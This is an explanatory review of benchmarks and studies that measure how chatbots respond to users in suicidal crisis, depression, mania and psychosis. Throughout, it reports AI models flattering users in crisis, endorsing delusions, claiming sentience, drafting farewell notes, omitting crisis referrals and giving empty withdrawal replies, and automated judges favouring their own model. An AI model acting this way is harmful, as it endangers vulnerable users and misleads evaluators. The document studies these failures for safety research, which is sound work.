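The models rarely missed signs of suicide risk, but about half the time they failed to ask about them. Without asking, a model can't determine whether the user needs emergency help or a routine appointment. The models failed to guide people to care in more varied ways. The most common failure, naming no specific 24-hour crisis service, accounted for 41 of the 134 harmful ratings. The percentages somewhat understate the problem because they include conversations in which the simulated patient was not at risk.

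The clinicians agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, used as an automated judge, reached 0.81 with their majority verdict, and three other automated judges reached between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority verdict is steadier than a single opinion, so GPT-4o's higher figure doesn't show that it was more reliable than a clinician. When GPT-4o was counted as one more rater alongside the clinicians, overall agreement was 0.76, so it was about as consistent as another clinician would have been.

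Agreement is likely to be lower elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the six clinicians worked for the same company, trained together on the rubric and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Second, the 0.77 figure pools all five dimensions. If models nearly always notice risk but often fail to ask about it, two raters will match fairly often just because they are rating the same dimension. In DistressBench, for example, clinicians' agreement was 0.64 when pooled and 0.43 when averaged over separate dimensions.

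The most common disagreement (63 of 229) was between a clinician who chose "best practice" and another who chose "high potential for harm". The four judges caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that most clinicians considered potentially harmful. They did much better than on *CounselBench*, but still missed roughly one in five.

The simulated patients were less convincing than the scoring. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave an average of 3.4 for how realistically the patients presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. Some raters said the patients repeated themselves, and Belli's team has since changed the software to reduce this.

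A bigger problem is that the patients didn't hold things back as instructed. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a patient disclosed risk matched the profile only 36.5% of the time, and guessing among the three levels would match about a third of the time. The intended level of risk came across better, matching the profile in 71.6% of ratings, but when clinicians disagreed, they nearly always saw less risk than the profile specified. The validation therefore supports VERA-MH's scoring much more than its claim to test models on people who hide their distress.

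### VERA-MH scores for newer models

Belli and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They report a grid of 20 percentages per model, which preserves detail but makes the models hard to rank. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business School working paper with several of the same authors, gives ten general-purpose models scores out of 100. Detection was again the strongest dimension, and no model scored above 30 for guiding users to human care.

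Spring Health has run VERA-MH on its own AI, which scored 76 overall and later 82. The company states that even the 76 beat general-purpose models, and that its engineers used VERA-MH to find where to improve. That is a good use of a benchmark, but the scores are a poor basis for comparison because the company wrote the rubric, employed the clinicians who validated it, and then improved its product against it. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune their models to the fixed set of patients. However, outsiders can check the results, since the code is open and evaluating one developer's model costs about $220.

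VERA-MH tests models through their API, so its scores don't reflect app features such as a pop-up with a hotline number or a transfer to a human counsellor.

### A separate rubric for every conversation

DistressBench uses user messages written in advance by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors instead of a simulated patient. Its 718 conversations cover 23 kinds of distress, including suicidal thoughts, grief, psychosis and eating disorders. Of the conversations, 299 have a single user message and 419 have several, nearly always three. The tested model writes every reply, but its replies don't change the user's next message.

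Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria, and each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20. For example, a criterion might require the reply to name 988, the US suicide hotline. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Three automated judges decide by majority vote which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of the rubric.

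Three clinicians checked a sample of 75 tasks. The judges agreed with individual clinicians at an average kappa of 0.73, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.64. This comparison gives the judges an advantage because they vote as a panel.

Rein and colleagues ran 25 models three times each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of weighted criteria met | Conversations with every criterion met |
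|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 88.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.4% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.4% | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.6% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 69.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2% | 0.2% |

Replies that the clinicians wrote or revised scored 98.7%, which shows that replies can meet the criteria. The score isn't a human baseline, because the clinicians could see the rubric and the models could not.

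Meta made the first and last models in the table and the second and third in the full ranking. The result deserves scrutiny because Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025 and one of the three judges was a Meta model. Rein and colleagues rescored the replies with three judges from other developers and got the same top five in the same order, so bias in the Meta judge is unlikely to explain the result.

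Long replies can score higher because they can meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words in its final reply, against 320 for the typical model. After a statistical adjustment for length, it fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment probably goes too far, since a safety plan requires more words. But someone in a crisis may not read 747 words, and VERA-MH marks a model down for giving resources in an overwhelming way.

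The dimensions show where models lose points:

| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassionate engagement | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifying the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Actionable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

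The most worrying weakness is in de-escalation, which means giving the user practical steps to reduce their distress. The low scores for disclaimers, such as a reminder that the model isn't a clinician, matter less because the drafting software put a disclaimer criterion into every rubric and the clinicians then cut its weight to about 5% of the total.

### What the 35% figure means

DistressBench drew attention because models recognised a crisis but did not provide adequate resources in 35.3% of cases. The TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported this as a frequent failure to refer users to resources. The figure is easy to misread as the share of users who got no crisis referral.

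Rein and colleagues found 36,337 conversations in which a model met every criterion for identifying the distress. In 12,824 of them, the final reply missed at least one criterion for resources. A reply that urged the user to call a therapist but left out the hotline named in the rubric would count as a miss.

They then examined 200 of these misses. A language model read them first, and one of the researchers checked a subset. The tested model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of the 200, and had named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. It offered no route in the other 5.5%, so if the sample is representative, about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis ended without any referral. In 8% of the sample, the model offered nothing adequate to the danger. These failures are serious, but much rarer than one in three.

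The gap varied widely between models. Muse Spark 1.2 missed a resource criterion in 15.9% of the crises it recognised. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model, did so in 69.6% of those it recognised, and it recognised far fewer. Average scores barely changed as the danger increased, from 70.0% when the user was planning an attempt to 71.9% when the user was acting on a plan.

### One message or three

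Models averaged 74.2% on single-message conversations and 68.5% on longer ones. The two groups contain different cases with different rubrics, so the gap can't show whether models get worse as a conversation goes on.

The scoring rule may explain the whole gap. The judges score only the last reply, so a model that gives a hotline number in its first reply and doesn't repeat it in its third gets no credit for it. When Rein and colleagues rescored 41 of the longer conversations and gave credit for anything in any reply, the share of criteria met rose by about 12 percentage points, twice the gap. Their rule has the opposite bias, since it gives a model three chances instead of one.

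The researchers also had clinicians rate the safety of individual replies to see whether quality declined. The clinicians' agreement was close to zero (0.03), so the researchers withdrew the analysis.

A supplement to DistressBench contains 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each between human testers and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often flattering agreement with a user in crisis. But they were trying to provoke failures and held no short conversations for comparison.

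### Open danger and indirect signs

The company mpathic tested six models in May 2026 with role plays designed by 50 licensed clinicians. It used 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns for suicide risk and a separate benchmark for eating disorders. Axios reports in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that leading AI developers pay mpathic to improve how their models handle such conversations. Its potential customers therefore include the companies whose models it ranks.

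The six models did best on suicide risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but not always proactive enough, according to GeekWire. All six did worse on eating disorders, where users often present the problem as dieting, discipline or fitness, so a model may simply help with the diet.

This contrast is plausible but not conclusive, because the two benchmarks use different scenarios and one may be harder. Results within the suicide benchmark give it some support, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious signs and worse with subtle early ones. On DistressBench, however, eating disorders were not among the three lowest-scoring categories, perhaps because most of its users state their distress openly. Transluce found a similar divide, with newer models much better in obvious crises but still sometimes struggling with fiction and roleplay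 about suicide.

### When to refer and how often

Under all of these tests, a model should direct someone at risk towards human help. The tests differ on how often it should do so and whether it should keep talking with the person afterwards.

The argument for always including a referral is that the user may have told no one else about their suicidal thoughts. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about hers but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. One case can't show whether different replies would have saved her, but it does show that people in therapy don't always tell their therapist about suicidal thoughts. Most of the young chatbot users in RAND's survey had told nobody either.

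A mechanical referral can feel like a dismissal. Judd, Vaz and colleagues warn in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that a chatbot that withdraws when a user mentions suicide may discourage them from seeking further help or make them feel abandoned. When Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models in 2025, only Claude and Grok 3 regularly invited the user to keep talking. Sentio, which trains therapists, says that further conversation might support a user until they reach a person, but that a system that can't keep anyone safe might do better to stop and insist on a crisis service.

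Claude Fable 5 gave an empty final reply, the most extreme form of withdrawal, in 7.5% of its DistressBench attempts. This happened in 34% of conversations with escalating agitation but in fewer than 1% of those about suicide planning. Rein and colleagues suspect that a filter caused the empty replies, but they couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. A test that rewards refusals would have counted these replies as successes.

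The two benchmarks partly conflict. Suppose a model gives the hotline number immediately, the user refuses to call, and the model uses its next two replies to find out why. A clinician might well do the same. VERA-MH scores the whole conversation, with credit for addressing obstacles and lower marks for repetition. DistressBench could penalise the model for leaving the number out of its last reply. In 25 of the 120 multi-turn conversations among the 200 misses, the model had offered a way to get help earlier and then dropped it. A developer who optimised for DistressBench could end up with a chatbot that repeats the number in every message.

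Models often prefer replies that leave resources out. Rein and colleagues showed models their failed replies beside clinicians' replies that met the missing criterion, without revealing who had written which. The models chose the clinicians' version only about 10% of the time. When the missing item was a resource, they explicitly defended the omission in 39% of their explanations. Part of the preference for their own replies was due to style, since they chose the alternative 34% of the time when another model had written it.

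None of these studies followed real users to see whether a referral led to a call or whether repeated referrals drove them away. Clinicians' judgement doesn't answer these questions either, because on DistressBench their agreement on whether they would send a reply to the user was barely above chance (kappa = 0.05). They agreed on 89.5% of the criteria about resources, but those mostly require checking whether a reply contains something specific.

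## Risk that builds up over many turns

Scores fell in longer conversations in both the Georgia Tech study and MindEval, but neither study could show why. To test whether length itself makes replies worse, researchers have to keep the user's disclosures the same and change only how they present them to the model.

### The same five messages in three formats

In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this for suicide risk. They invented 12 users and wrote five messages for each. Eight users move towards a suicidal crisis. Their first message expresses general distress, the third contains the first real sign of suicide risk, and the fifth calls for immediate help from other people. Four of the eight disclose the risk openly, while the others hint at it, play it down or contradict themselves.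 The remaining four users are in severe distress but not suicidal.

A psychiatrist and two other experts first decided how urgent each reply needed to be and by which message the model had to direct the user to help. Liu and colleagues then tested the consumer versions, not the API, of ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and ByteDance's Doubao (Seed2.1) in July and August 2026.

Each model received the messages in three formats. In the first, every message opened a new conversation and the model saw nothing else. The second also used a new conversation each time, but the prompt listed everything the user had said so far and told the model to consider all of it. The third was an ordinary conversation, with the model's replies between the user's messages. Eight at-risk users and three models make 24 cases per format:

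| | Latest message only | Recap of all messages | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable help offered in time | 10 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Suitable help by the third message | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Suitable help by the fourth message | 9 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Suitable help by the fifth message | 15 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Replies that recognised suicide risk | 65% | 85% | 71% |
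| Replies that asked directly about safety | 48% | 73% | 56% |
| Replies less urgent than required | 39% | 18% | 33% |
| Replies that saw suicide risk in users who weren't suicidal | 12% | 22% | 18% |

The models offered suitable help in time 37.5 percentage points less often in ordinary conversation than with the recap (95% confidence interval 25 to 50). The user had disclosed the same things in both formats, so missing information can't explain the gap. The rate was only 8 points higher when the models had the whole conversation than when they had only the latest message, and that difference was not statistically significant.

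The recap did better for seven of the eight users and tied for the other. This is a small sample, but if the formats were equally good, the probability that all seven differences would favor the same format is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. Correcting for the study's two main comparisons raises this to 0.031.

However, the three chatbots behaved very differently. In ordinary conversation, Doubao recognized suicide risk in seven fewer of its eight users than it did with the recap, and Gemini in three fewer, while ChatGPT recognized it in one more. Without Doubao, the total would fall by only two cases out of 16. A chatbot can evidently lose track of suicide risk within five messages, but the study gives little reason to think that all of them do.

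Benchmarks usually compare short conversations with longer ones about different people, as DistressBench does, so the difficulty of the cases changes with length. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same messages throughout. But their recap also gathered the disclosures in one place, removed the model's replies and added an instruction to consider everything. They stress that they can't tell which of these changes mattered. They could have tested the effect of the instruction by adding it to the ordinary conversation, and the effect of the model's replies by leaving them in the recap.

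The prewritten messages may also have put the ordinary format at a disadvantage. If a model asked whether the user was safe, the next message didn't include an answer. A real person might have answered and given the model more information.

### Where the claim that models get lost comes from

An earlier experiment did include a recap after a full conversation, but its tasks were unrelated to mental health. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems. The paper is the main source of the claim that models lose track over several turns, and ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, named it one of its outstanding papers.

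The researchers split each task into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. The researchers ran each task ten times in each format, which produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

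Models scored 39% lower on average when a task arrived in pieces over several messages. They kept 95% of their original score when they received the same pieces in a single message, so splitting the text wasn't the problem. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. If models are similarly inconsistent in conversations about distress, two people who disclose the same things could get replies of very different quality.

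Laban and colleagues traced the problem partly to models answering too early. A model would guess the missing details, propose a complete solution and keep building on it after new information showed it was wrong. Models also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. In therapy, the equivalent would be advising a man on his sleep before learning that he has lost his job, and then treating the job loss as another reason for the same advice.

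The recap experiment helps separate two explanations that Liu and colleagues could not tell apart. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91% when it received all the pieces in one message and 59% when they came one at a time. When the user restated everything at the end of the conversation, it scored 77%, recovering more than half of the loss. That was still 14 points lower than when it received the same information with no earlier conversation, which suggests that the conversation itself also lowered its score. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern.

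Reasoning models got lost too. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its single-message performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, the same as the average for all 15 models. Laban and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning does not by itself help a model manage a conversation. They suggest that the reasoning models' replies, which were a third longer, left more room for unfounded assumptions. Their conclusion fairly describes these two models from early 2025, but the experiment didn't compare either with a matched version without reasoning.

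### Newer models and harmless extra messages

The effect has since shrunk but not disappeared. The drop was 33% when Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found a larger gap on 414 tasks adapted from the same collection. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.7% when given the whole task at once and 55.4% when given it in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 3 points on code but 51 on database queries, so a model that does well in one kind of conversation may do badly in another.

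Their experiment also tests length more directly than the others. They inserted pairs of user messages that asked for clarification without changing the task. One pair lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points. In a further test with four models, four pairs lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. Four pairs that each proposed a change and then withdrew it lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, and the wrong answers often contained the withdrawn proposal. On these tasks, added messages reduced accuracy even when they contained nothing new, and reduced it more when they were confusing.

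People in distress also take things back, but disregarding what they retract can be a mistake. If a user hints at suicide and then says it was a joke, a model that disregards the hint would score well on Chen and colleagues' test but fall short of a clinician's standards.

Models can avoid getting lost over many turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of models that look up documents before answering, found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training closed 75% to 100% of the gap between single-message and multi-turn performance on maths problems. OpenAI may have reduced the decline in conversations about suicide and self-harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-turn test in which replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5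 got worse as messages accumulated, while the October version stayed fairly stable.

Reasoning looks more useful in a newer test of long conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. A model recommending flowers, for example, might have to remember that the user mentioned a cat 40 turns earlier and avoid flowers that could poison it. Turning reasoning on raised the scores of all five models that offered the choice by 7 to 14 points. This matched comparison suggests that reasoning can help a model keep track of what a user has said. Even so, the best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41% of its replies.

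Ye and colleagues also tried deleting the model's earlier replies from the transcript, which helped on one type of task and hurt on another. Deleting them in a conversation about suicide could be risky, since the transcript would no longer show whether the model had already asked about the user's safety.

### Thirty simulated patients who push for agreement

A model that remembers the whole conversation can still do harm by agreeing with too much of what the user has said. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of failure with SIM-VAIL, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* in *Nature Medicine*. They gave each simulated patient one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being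 abandoned. The aims were to have a belief confirmed, get support for something risky, be reassured, rely on the chatbot emotionally, play down symptoms or present symptoms as admirable.

This produced 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each patient three times with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations. It was told to stay in character and steer the tested model towards an unsafe reply without revealing that aim. A conversation ended when Claude judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns, each a message and a reply.

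An automated judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, such as reinforcing distorted beliefs, encouraging dependence and enabling self-harm. It scored each turn without seeing the rest of the conversation. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation as a whole. Most of the results are for a general dimension called "concerning behaviour".

The scores for concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, most steeply for patients with mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four patterns. Some stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some became concerning soon after the first turn and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered. Replies to healthy simulated users with the same six aims were less concerning, so the aims alone don't explain the results.

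Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, and Grok 4 the highest. With the other eight models, at least 482 of 720 conversations included a reply that scored 7 or more. The simulated patient was trying to make the conversations go badly, so this two-thirds figure can't be taken as the rate for real conversations.

Claude's lead deserves some caution because Claude models also played the patient and did the scoring. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9. The researchers compare this with the 3.02 that the Claude judge gave GPT-5, the next-best model, although scores from different judges aren't strictly comparable. They also found that judges were more lenient towards replies from the exact model doing the judging.

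### What the doctors' ratings support

To check the turn scores, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings across 375 of the turns. They didn't know which model had written the reply or how the judge had scored it. The judge's scores correlated with the doctors' ratings at 0.49, while two doctors' ratings of the same turn correlated at 0.41. The judge therefore predicted a doctor's rating about as well as another doctor would.

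That is a low bar, although Weilnhammer and colleagues call the judge's reliability and validity excellent. They removed differences in the doctors' overall strictness before calculating the correlations, so the figures show moderate agreement about which replies were worse, but not about how bad they were. The doctors also may not have been mental-health specialists. Ten gave a specialty, but none gave psychiatry, and 17 didn't state one. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, also scored a third of the whole conversations and agreed with the judge much more closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.73), but he had helped write the patient profiles.

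SIM-VAIL's doctors rated its patients' realism 4.15 out of 5 on average, higher than the rating for VERA-MH's patients. The comparison is rough because SIM-VAIL's doctors saw one message at a time, and repetition or unusually easy disclosure shows up only over a whole conversation.

### How kind replies can deepen a withdrawal

In the preprint *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for the pattern named in the title and sketched a version of it for each vulnerability. In the depression loop, the chatbot validates a user's hopelessness or withdrawal, the user feels understood and withdraws further, and the chatbot validates that too.

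One profile in the paper's supplement describes a depressed person who cancels plans, skips therapy and asks whether this is all right. Suppose a woman like this tells a chatbot she has cancelled dinner with a friend because she is exhausted. The chatbot replies warmly that she is right to listen to her body and that a good friend will understand. She feels relieved because she no longer has to go and because she feels understood. That relief makes it easier to cancel the next time.

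A few days later, she writes that she has skipped therapy. If this is the same conversation, approving again would be consistent with the chatbot's earlier approval. She now has fewer pleasant experiences and less contact with anyone who might notice her getting worse. When her friend stops inviting her, she takes it as proof that nobody wants her around. The chatbot is still available and its replies are still kind, so she turns to it more often.

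The harm comes from approving each further withdrawal, even if no single reply is cruel or obviously wrong. Cancelling one dinner may be sensible, but as the cancellations continued, behavioural activation would have helped her resume a little of what she had given up. A better second reply might acknowledge how tired she is, mention that she has now cancelled twice, and ask whether she could manage a short phone call with her therapist.

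SIM-VAIL's turn scores are poorly suited to detecting risk that builds up over many turns. Because the judge sees each turn alone, it could give the sixth approval the same score as the first, even though the sixth is much more worrying. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't show how earlier context changes the meaning of a reply.

### Whether one bad reply leads to another

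The rising scores don't prove that the chatbots were caught in loops, because the simulated patients were pushing for unsafe replies and their messages may have become more extreme. To investigate, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and changed what came before or after it.

When the patient's preceding message was rewritten to be calmer, the model's new reply was much less concerning. Models evidently react strongly to the latest message, so some of the rise in risk over many turns probably came from what the patients said.

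In the second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The model's later replies were also less concerning, by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and stayed so for the five turns they tracked. The effect is small, but it is direct evidence that a bad reply makes further bad replies more likely. Some of the effect may have come through the patient, who also responded to the safer reply, but the patient and the model would influence each other in a real conversation too.

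### Scoring the conversation or its last message

Morrin and colleagues argue that safety tests should score the whole conversation. They say that people can drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, but that many tests judge only a single reply or the last of a few. They want evaluators to report when warning signs first appear, how they develop, and when the chatbot responds to them. A chatbot could pass a test that scores only the last message even if it encouraged a manic user's plans for six turns before recommending sleep.

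The argument is sound, but the scoring method doesn't always change the result much. In the ordinary conversations tested by Liu and colleagues, 13 of the 24 final replies offered suitable help, and in 12 cases the help had come in time, so scoring only the final reply would have overrated the chatbots by one case. When the chatbots saw only the latest message, scoring this way would have overrated them by five cases.

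SIM-VAIL's average turn scores also correlated at 0.87 with the scores for whole conversations. A judge may therefore only need to read each complete transcript once to rank models. Turn scores are more useful for finding where a conversation went wrong, which a developer needs to know to fix the problem.

Scoring each turn together with everything before it would address the problem of repeated approval, but it requires much more reading. For *n* turns, the judge reads *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 turns instead of *n*, which is 55 instead of 10 for a ten-turn conversation and 820 instead of 40 for a 40-turn one. This is affordable with an automated judge, but much less so with people. SIM-VAIL's doctors received $65 for a session of about 16 turns, or roughly $4 per rating. At that rate, having one doctor rate each of the 6,329 turns would cost about $26,000.

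One doctor per turn wouldn't be enough, because a single rating had a reliability of only 0.31. By the formula for averaging raters, reaching 0.75 would take seven doctors per turn, which would cost about $180,000.

Raters agree much better when the questions are specific. Liu and colleagues' two raters reached weighted kappas between 0.82 and 0.87 on whether a reply recognised suicide risk, asked about it, was urgent enough and offered suitable help. Evaluators could therefore record the turn at which each of these first happens, much as medical researchers record the time until a patient recovers or relapses. This would work well for suicide risk, where a model often fails by acting too late. It would work less well for the depressed woman's conversation, because there is no obvious turn at which kindness becomes a mistake, so someone has to read the whole exchange and judge it.

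A transcript alone is not enough to assess risk because, as Morrin and colleagues point out, two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. They recommend asking participants after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then tracking their sleep and behaviour. They also recommend checking short tests against much longer conversations. SIM-VAIL stops after ten turns, while the harmful conversations that Morrin and colleagues describe often last hundreds of exchanges.

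## Delusions, mania and the change between model generations

Some people who talk with a chatbot for weeks come to believe that it is conscious, that the two of them are in love, or that they have made a world-changing discovery together. Journalists call the most serious cases AI psychosis. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) caution that many of these people already had a mental-health condition and that it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused their symptoms. A person may also stay up all night with a chatbot because they are already becoming manic.

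A chatbot can strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it, even if the chatbot didn't start it. Au Yeung's team found that many models did this in simulated conversations. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and later studies show which of these newer models still agree with delusions.

### 157 simulated users

For its August 2026 test, Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult. The simulated users had 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. That is about four conversations per pairing if every variant talked with every user. Because the users stay the same, a newer model can't score better just by getting easier cases.

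Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, including people from the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and the helpline Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate these behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the other seven are exploratory, which means that nobody yet knows how much harm they do. Transluce checked both its judges and its simulated users using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about real use.

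The companies being tested supplied some of that data. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. Transluce therefore had to trust two of the developers to describe their own users accurately. It signed legal agreements with both companies and with Google DeepMind, and has published the template and a statement of how the terms might affect its independence. It also released the transcripts, user profiles and rubrics, so others can check the scores by running another judge on the same conversations.

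Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of their conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. It also found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models helped users connect with other people much more often than earlier models did.

Transluce deliberately chose difficult users, so these percentages don't estimate how often chatbots reinforce delusions in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models. The newest models differ so much that a user who switched from the best to the worst would lose much of the improvement of the past two years.

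### Letters, stories and business plans

Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user. In a few conversations, they helped with preparations for death, such as farewell notes.

Suppose a man asks a model for help with a letter that his sister will read once he is gone, and mentions that he has found a new home for his dog. This would alarm a clinician, because giving away a pet can be a warning sign of suicide. But the model can complete the task by writing a warm letter with clear instructions about the dog and a good last line, without asking the man where he is going.

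Training probably adds to the problem, since developers reward models for doing what users ask. The request may also be the only sign that a user is at risk. Grin Lord, who runs mpathic, told Axios that most people at risk don't say so directly but show it through their behaviour over time.

Models also give harmful replies when they have evidently noticed the danger. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which more often produced the harmful text without expressing concern, but the reply would still pass a rubric that only checks for a crisis referral.

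It is less clear what a model should do instead. Novelists write about suicide, and some people may write about their own suicidal thoughts to cope with them. Transluce calls such writing a grey area. Refusing every dark story would fail many users who are in no danger, but asking the man who the letter is for would do little harm.

Task requests can also feed grandiose beliefs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used as a test a real conversation in which the user wanted a valuation of his inventions and told the chatbot to be optimistic because he was also a great salesman. Claude Opus complied, advising him to license one invention, which had supposedly broken a widely used form of encryption, to governments and defence contractors. Anyone preparing a sales pitch might want that kind of help, but it could give someone in a manic episode a reason to resign from a job or spend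 the family's savings.

### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, started with 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. GPT-4o had written about 90% of the chatbot messages and GPT-5 the rest. The team selected conversation histories of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or expressing romantic interest in the user. Eight team members read the selected histories. They kept 589 from 18 people and used some histories for more than one behaviour.

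The tested model first receives the user's opening message and replies. A judge scores that reply, and the software discards it. Next, the model receives the opening message, the original chatbot's reply and the user's second message, and replies again. This continues to the end of the stretch, so a history with ten user messages yields ten scored replies. The model never receives its own earlier replies, only the original chatbot's.

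Users in real histories sometimes give a model a chance to help that simulated users rarely give, because most simulated users push steadily towards a bad answer. In one real history, the user pointed out that a remembered scene in a car never happened, and wondered whether it was a vision implanted from outside reality. The user had half-noticed that something was wrong, but Grok explained it away by replying that the scene was exactly such a vision.

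The method also has a drawback common to tests with prewritten messages: the user's replies don't adapt to what the model says. If GPT-5.4 gently questions a belief, the user carries on as though GPT-4o had agreed with it. The test therefore measures whether a model can recover a conversation that another model has mishandled. It doesn't measure whether the model would have mishandled the conversation itself, and some models might never do so. Still, models do inherit such conversations in practice, when a company updates its chatbot and users continue their old chats with the new model.

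The sample is also very small, with eighteen people contributing between 3 and 99 stretches each. Leaving out any one of them didn't reverse any of the main comparisons. The results on harm are the weakest, because the histories used to measure discouragement of self-harm come from six people, and those used to measure facilitation of it come from five.

The judge, GPT-5.1, is another source of error. It matched the majority verdict of human raters on these 16 behaviours about 80% of the time (kappa 0.51). That is good enough to compare models over hundreds of replies, but not to decide whether a particular reply was delusional. OpenAI and Google helped fund the research.

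### Rates for older and newer models

These are the shares of replies that showed four of the 16 behaviours. A high figure is bad in the first three columns and good in the last:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents its sentience | Claims grand significance | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 23.6% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
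| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 18.5% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 32.6% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 20.6% |
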